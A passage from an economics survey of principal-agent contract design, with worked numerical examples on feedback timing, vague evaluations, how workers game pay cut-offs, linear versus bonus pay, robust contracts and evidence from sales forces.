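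Suppose a developer first builds a component and then finishes the product. Building with effort costs him 0.1 and raises the chance of a good component from 0.1 to 0.5. Finishing with effort costs 1 and, if the component is good, raises the chance of a successful product from 0.4 to 0.8. The two projects below differ only in what happens after a poor component. The wage bills come from Chen and Chiu's formulas, except those in the last column, which apply the same model to a result that the developer learns only when he is paid.

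| Chance of success after a poor component | No review | Review, developer knows the result | Review, developer learns the result on payday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 without effort, 0.5 with it | 2.17 | 2.63 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 without effort, 0.25 with it | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.57 |

In both projects, a developer who knows his component is poor needs a bonus of 5 to keep working, but 3.33 is enough if there is no review. Chen and Chiu describe this as damage to morale. In the first project, he often collects the large bonus even if he stops trying, which makes it expensive. A large bonus for poor components also weakens his reason to build a good one. In the second project, success after a poor component almost always requires effort, so the bonus leaves him little rent. After a good component, the principal can cut the bonus to 2.5.

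In this model, disclosing the result can lower the wage bill only if effort multiplies the chance of success by more after a poor result than after a good one. The first project doesn't meet this condition, because effort multiplies the chance by 1.67 after a poor component and by 2 after a good one. The second does, with multiples of 5 and 2. Reviews are more useful if the principal would accept less effort after a poor result, because she then doesn't have to pay to motivate the extra effort.

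A review is less useful when only the principal sees the result. In the second project, the developer would stop believing her because she would want to call every component good in order to offer 2.5 instead of 5.

Feedback also lets the agent stop once he has succeeded. Suppose he can work on each of two days at a cost of 1 per day, succeeds with probability 0.5 on a day he works, and earns a bonus for at least one success. If he learns the first day's result, a bonus of 2 is enough to make him work until he succeeds. On average, he works for 1.5 days and the principal pays 1.5. If he doesn't learn it, the bonus has to be 4 to make him work on both days, because on the second day there is an even chance that he has already earned it. The principal then pays 3 on average for two days of work.

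In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) find the best compromise when performance is all or nothing and the principal wants as much effort as possible, net of pay. She should start with a silent phase, in which the agent works without a break and gets no feedback. She should then tell him everything and let him stop as soon as he has met the standard. The silence should all come first because hiding information becomes more expensive as time passes.

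### Learning from one's own pay

A principal who pays according to an evaluation can't keep it secret, because the agent can infer it from his wage. *Vague by Design* (Ostrizek, 2022) shows that this can make a noisy evaluation better than an exact one, even when exact ones are free. In the model, an agent works for two periods, and neither he nor the principal knows his ability, which affects how much his effort achieves. Both learn about his ability from the first evaluation. The principal can't commit in the first period to what she will pay in the second.

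Suppose effort raises the chance of a good result from 0.2 to 0.8 if the agent is able and to only 0.25 if he isn't, and both are equally likely. With an exact evaluation, he is 76% sure that he is able after seeing a good result and 21% sure after seeing a bad one. After a bad result he thinks effort achieves little, so he needs a very large bonus, which is risky for him. The table, calculated from Ostrizek's model, shows the cost of risk for an agent with square-root utility, an effort cost of 1 and no binding wage floor.

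| First-period evaluation | Cost of risk in first period | Average cost of risk in second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.36 | 4.54 | 6.9 |
| Tough: marks 10% of good results as bad | 2.91 | 3.76 | 6.7 |
| Lenient: marks 10% of bad results as good | 2.86 | 4.27 | 7.1 |

Noise in the first evaluation makes first-period incentives more expensive. A tough evaluation more than makes up for this in the second period, because an agent with a bad mark can believe that his result may have been good. Under a lenient evaluation, a bad mark is as discouraging as it is under an exact one. The second evaluation should be exact, because nobody will use what the agent learns from it.

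The gain from noise depends on effort achieving much more for able agents than for less able ones. In this example, the exact evaluation would be cheaper than the tough one if effort raised a less able agent's chance of success to 0.4 instead of 0.25. A revised version, *Value by Design* (Ostrizek, 2025), limits the case for toughness to jobs where ability and effort are strong complements. The principal should still reveal information that is only about effort. Ostrizek also finds that leniency is better if effort matters most for less able agents, because the agents who are expensive to motivate are then the ones who think they can succeed without trying.

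An overconfident agent takes less pay to motivate, and a tough evaluation preserves his overconfidence because he can blame a bad mark on the evaluation. If an agent underrates himself, vague feedback can do harm by prolonging the mistake, so the principal should use an exact evaluation, or a lenient one if learning is too costly.

Some experimental evidence suggests that overconfidence matters. In *Ambiguity in performance pay*, Cooper and Johnson (2026) found that people were less likely to choose and complete a task when they had information about their ability at it, mainly because the information made them less overconfident. Modest ambiguity about how performance affected pay also discouraged them, so a firm that wants to be vague about ability should still be clear about the pay rule.

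### Ratings that work through reputation

Some agents work hard even without a bonus because they want to impress future employers, a motive economists call career concerns. These employers expect a certain effort and estimate the agent's ability from his record, so he gains from extra effort only if they mistake its results for ability.

For example, suppose a salesperson's sales equal his ability plus his effort plus luck, while his activity log equals his effort plus an error. Ability, luck and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. If employers see both records, they ignore the log because it contains no information about ability, and one more unit of effort raises their estimate of his ability by 0.5. If they see only a rating equal to sales plus 0.73 times the log, the extra unit raises their estimate by 0.68. The rating motivates him more, but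 it explains only 39% of the variation in ability, compared with 50% when employers see both records.

In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) find the rating that produces the most effort when work continues over time. It is a linear function of past observations of different types and ages. In an earlier version, they describe it as the sum of two parts, one reflecting the rater's beliefs and the other the agent's preferences. More effort today may lower some of the agent's future ratings.

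This rating hides its components but doesn't sort the total into grades, so it isn't coarse in the way a pass mark is. It also depends on mixing effort with ability, since an agent motivated by reputation works because the audience can't separate the two. Ostrizek's principal, who motivates the agent with a bonus, would like to avoid this mixing because then measuring the agent's effort also teaches him about his ability.

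## How do agents exploit cut-offs?

An agent who can track his own results doesn't need the principal to tell him how he is doing. If he also knows the cut-off, he can aim for it in ways that raise his pay without helping the principal.

Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 100 for scoring at least 10 points in a month, and he has 9 points just before the month ends. A fair bet of one point would leave him with 8 or 10. His expected score wouldn't change, but his expected pay would rise from 0 to 50. If he has 9 points in each of two months, he can be sure of one bonus by holding back a point from the first month, so that he scores 8 and then 10. An agent who already has 10 points, or who has so few that he can't reach 10, has no reason to keep working.

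### Linear pay when the agent can see his progress

Suppose a risk-neutral salesperson can make at most one sale a week for three weeks. Working costs him 1 per week and raises his chance of a sale from 0.2 to 0.6. If he earns a bonus for making at least two sales, it has to be about 5.83 to make him work whenever his effort could still affect whether he gets it. Even then, he idles in the third week 52% of the time, because he has already made two sales or hasn't made any. A commission of 2.5 per sale makes him work every week, because the next sale is always worth the same.

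| Pay | Average weeks worked | Average sales | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 5.83 for at least two sales | 2.48 | 1.59 | 3.78 |
| Commission of 2.5 per sale | 3 | 1.80 | 4.50 |

The commission is better than this bonus only if a sale is worth more than about 3.5 to the principal. The bonus wastes some of the third week but leaves the salesperson less rent.

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives conditions under which linear pay is the best of all contracts. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion and can change his effort at any time in response to his results. The principal pays him once, at the end, and can base the payment on the whole history of results.

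Holmström explains the argument with an agent who makes one sale or none in each period and whose effort costs him money. The agent's past earnings don't affect his attitude to future risks, so the principal faces the same problem in every period and offers the same bonus for a sale. The agent's total pay is then a fixed sum plus a constant amount per sale, regardless of when the sales occur. If there are several kinds of sale, each has its own rate, and the rates needn't be proportional to revenue.

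In the continuous-time version, total output is normally distributed and effort determines its mean, as in Mirrlees's example of the severe penalty. Mirrlees's scheme relies on the agent choosing his effort only once. If he could watch his total, he would idle while comfortably above the cut-off and work only when he came close to it. Linear pay improves slowly as data accumulate partly because it protects against this behaviour.

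The result requires that the agent can see his progress and that his aversion to risk doesn't change as he earns more. If it did, the best bonus for a sale could change too. Linear pay can also become negative after very bad results, which a wage floor would forbid.

### Agents who can add risk

*Managerial Incentives* (Diamond, 1995) shows that if the agent has access to insurance and every fair gamble, proportional pay costs no more than any other schedule that induces effort. *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) studies an agent who can add risk but not remove it. He chooses his effort, privately sees a preliminary result, and can then take any fair gamble before the principal sees the final output.

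With a pass mark of 10, an agent who has 6 points can bet them all on reaching 10, and he wins 60% of the time. A bonus of 100 is therefore worth 60 to him at 6 points and 90 at 9. His expected pay rises in a straight line up to the pass mark and is flat above it. This line is the concave envelope of the original pay schedule, meaning the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same construction to study persuasion. If the principal is risk neutral or risk averse, she loses nothing by offering the envelope itself as the contract, which gives the agent no reason to gamble. She can therefore consider only contracts that make the agent's utility a concave function of output.

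For a risk-neutral agent with a wage floor, the best of these contracts is linear. Suppose effort costs him 6 and has the following effect on output:

| Output | Probability with effort | Probability without effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An output of 100 is by far the best evidence of effort, so a principal who ignored gambling would pay a bonus of 20 for that output and nothing for any other. But an agent with an output of 50 can gamble on a coin toss that turns it into 0 or 100. This helps an idle agent more than a working agent, because an idle agent is more likely to have an output of 50.

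| Contract | If the agent can't gamble | If he can gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 20 for an output of 100 | He works and earns 8 on average | He idles and earns 7 |
| Bonus of 24 for an output of 100 | He works and earns 9.6 | He works and earns 14.4 |
| 24% of output | He works and earns 14.4 | He works and earns 14.4 |

Gambling raises the principal's cost of inducing effort from 8 to 14.4, but a large enough bonus costs her no more than linear pay. Barron and colleagues show that linear pay is strictly better if the principal is risk averse, because the bonus leads the agent to make the principal's income riskier. Linear pay would also be better if the available bets lost money on average.

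Even linear pay becomes expensive if the agent can risk very large losses. If a gamble could take output down to −100, the lowest wage would have to apply there, and the agent would need 24% of all output above −100. He would earn 38.4 on average. The principal would be better off paying nothing and accepting an idle agent's average output of 35.

When the agent is risk averse, pay needn't be linear in output. With square-root utility and an effort cost of 1, the cheapest contract that deters gambling in the same example pays 4 for an output of 50 and 16 for an output of 100. Pay is proportional to the square of output, which makes the agent's utility proportional to output. Barron and colleagues find that if the wage floor doesn't bind, the best contract often makes utility linear at low outputs and then follows the usual wage rule at high ones, where the agent's risk aversion is enough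 to stop him from gambling.

The case against a bonus also depends on which risks the agent can take. In *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, Palomino and Prat (2002) study a fund manager who chooses both effort and how risky the portfolio is. They find that a fixed bonus for returns above a threshold is best under general conditions. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to the fund manager having only a limited family of risks to choose from, whereas the agent in their own model can design a bet to exploit any gap in the pay scheme.

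### Guarantees against the worst case

In Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), a principal knows some of her agent's possible actions, but he may have any number of others, and she has no beliefs about what they are. She judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could give her. Both parties are risk neutral, and wages can't be negative.

Suppose the agent receives a third of output and has a known action that would give him an expected gain of 400. He will choose another action only if it gives him at least as much. The principal keeps twice what she pays him, so she is guaranteed an expected profit of at least 800. If the agent's share is α, her guarantee is (1 − α)/α times his expected gain from the best known action.

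For example, suppose the known action costs the agent 25 and produces an output of 50, 100 or 150 with equal probability. The best share of output to pay the agent is the square root of 25/100, or one half, and it guarantees the principal 25. The best single bonus is about 61 for an output of at least 100, and it guarantees her only 10. Under that bonus, the agent would gain about 16 on average from the known action, after its cost. He could gain as much from a costless action that produced exactly 100 about 26% of the time and nothing otherwise. The principal would then keep 39 about 26% of the time, or about 10 on average.

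Carroll proves that no other contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. This doesn't justify assuming linear pay in a model where the principal knows all the actions. If the agent's only alternative here were to idle and produce nothing, the best linear contract would give him a quarter of output instead of half. The theorem also doesn't cover contracts chosen at random. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that a principal can improve her guarantee by randomising between linear contracts whenever the best single linear contract gives the agent a positive share.

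Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, assume a different kind of ignorance. Their principal knows every action, its cost and its average output, but not how output varies around that average. They too assume risk neutrality and a wage floor of zero, and find that a linear contract guarantees her the most. In the example with gambling, average output is 60 with effort and 35 without. Paying 24% of output gives the principal 45.6 whatever the distributions are. A bonus of 20 for an output of 100 could leave her with only 28, because the agent would idle if effort produced 100 in 20% of cases and 50 in the rest, while idling produced 100 in 35% of cases and nothing in the rest.

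Dütting and colleagues also calculate how much a principal who knows everything can lose by using linear pay. Suppose an idle agent always produces 1, and one who works at a cost of 4/3 always produces 3. A bonus of 4/3 for an output of 3 leaves the principal with 5/3. A linear contract would have to give the agent two thirds of output to make him work, which leaves her with 1. With n possible actions, the principal can earn up to n times as much from the best contract as from the best linear one. The loss can be very large only if there are many actions and they differ widely in both cost and average output.

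Worst-case reasoning is very cautious, since few principals think that every conceivable action is available to their agents. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) instead assumes that the principal assigns probabilities to what she doesn't know, and shows that linear contracts are close to optimal when she is uncertain enough.

### Evidence from sales forces

Sales quotas often run for a fiscal year, and firms' fiscal years end in different months. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, used this variation in firm-level data from many industries to separate the effect of pay from the effect of the season. According to Steenburgh's summary of the results, reported revenue tends to rise in the last quarter of the fiscal year and dip in the first.

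Salespeople could produce this pattern by moving orders between years or by working harder as the deadline approaches. Steenburgh studied individual salespeople at a company that sells durable office products and concluded that lump-sum bonuses mainly made them work harder. A firm might be happy with that, but it would probably prefer the effort spread evenly over the year.

In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Larkin found clearer evidence of manipulation at a leading vendor of business software. The vendor's commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), the data covered 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal of around $350,000. For each deal, Larkin calculated how closing a quarter earlier or later would have changed the salesperson's earnings. He then estimated the extra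 discounts salespeople gave to close deals in the quarter that paid them the most. These discounts cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

A salesperson can earn more by offering a discount to move a deal into a quarter with a higher commission rate. Suppose his commission is 5% in one quarter and 10% in the next, because he expects to sell more then. Moving a $350,000 deal into the second quarter earns him an extra $17,500. If the customer wants a 10% discount in return, his gain falls by $3,500 to $14,000, while the vendor loses $35,000 of revenue. An accelerating commission has no single cut-off, so Larkin's result is evidence against any scheme that rewards bunching, including many detailed ones.

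Misra and Nair studied a contact lens manufacturer that paid its sales agents according to quotas. They modelled each agent's behaviour and simulated sales under other pay schemes. Stanford GSB (2011) reports their finding that removing quotas would raise profit, partly because agents with no chance of meeting a quota postponed their effort to the next period. The estimated gain depends on how well the model describes the agents.

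People who set cut-offs for others may also face cut-offs themselves. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to meeting a quota. These managers have a personal incentive to keep poor performers and to lower those workers' quotas. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13–15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

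All these studies concern salespeople or their managers, who can usually see how close they are to a quota. Salespeople can also influence when a customer signs. The results may not apply to call-centre staff whose employer grades a sample of recorded calls.

Linear pay doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation either. Holmström discusses Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure from sales goals opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties. A fixed commission for each new account would also have rewarded these unauthorized ones.

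### Which cut-offs are harder to exploit?

In many models that favour a single bonus, the agent chooses his effort before any evidence exists. The supervisor in Georgiadis and Szentes's model, for example, could listen to calls that the agent has already made. The agent can't stop early in response to the evidence, and he can't move finished work into another review if its date is recorded. But he can still gamble by choosing a risky method at the start. Barron and colleagues show that linear pay is again best for a risk-neutral agent who chooses his risks before he sees any results.

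Hiding the evidence from the agent also prevents him from stopping once he has passed, as in Fuchs's block reviews, and makes it harder for him to know when to take a bet or delay a result. Sales can't be hidden in this way because the agent sees them for himself. If he can see the evidence but not alter it, as with a customer survey run by someone else, he can't shift it to another period or add noise to it, but he can still relax when he sees that he has passed.

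Replacing one large step in pay with several small ones reduces what the agent can gain at any one of them. Suppose the agent with 9 points earns 20 for every 2 points instead of 100 for 10. The same fair bet now raises his expected pay by 10, from 80 to 90, instead of by 50. If arranging the bet, or moving a point to another month, costs him more than 10, he won't do it. He also has less reason to give up, because the next step is never far away. In a related result, Barron and colleagues conclude that when gambling is costly for agents, the principal can reward high output more than proportionally without causing them to gamble. But each step adds a category, so this solution gives up some of the saving in monitoring costs that made coarse pay attractive.

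A lenient pass mark gives an agent who works little reason to gamble or shift results, because he will almost certainly pass anyway. But it doesn't stop him from easing off once he is safely above the mark, and it may not deter an idle agent who can gamble. In Frick and colleagues' example with 10 signals and a pass mark of zero, half of idle agents fail. Suppose an agent who falls short could take a fair bet that leaves the average signal at either zero or −2. Only about 6% of idle agents would then fail, and the gap in utility between the wages for passing and failing would have to be about eight times as large to make the agent work. The wage floor in that example doesn't allow such a gap, so a lenient mark is safe only if the agent can't manipulate the signals like this.
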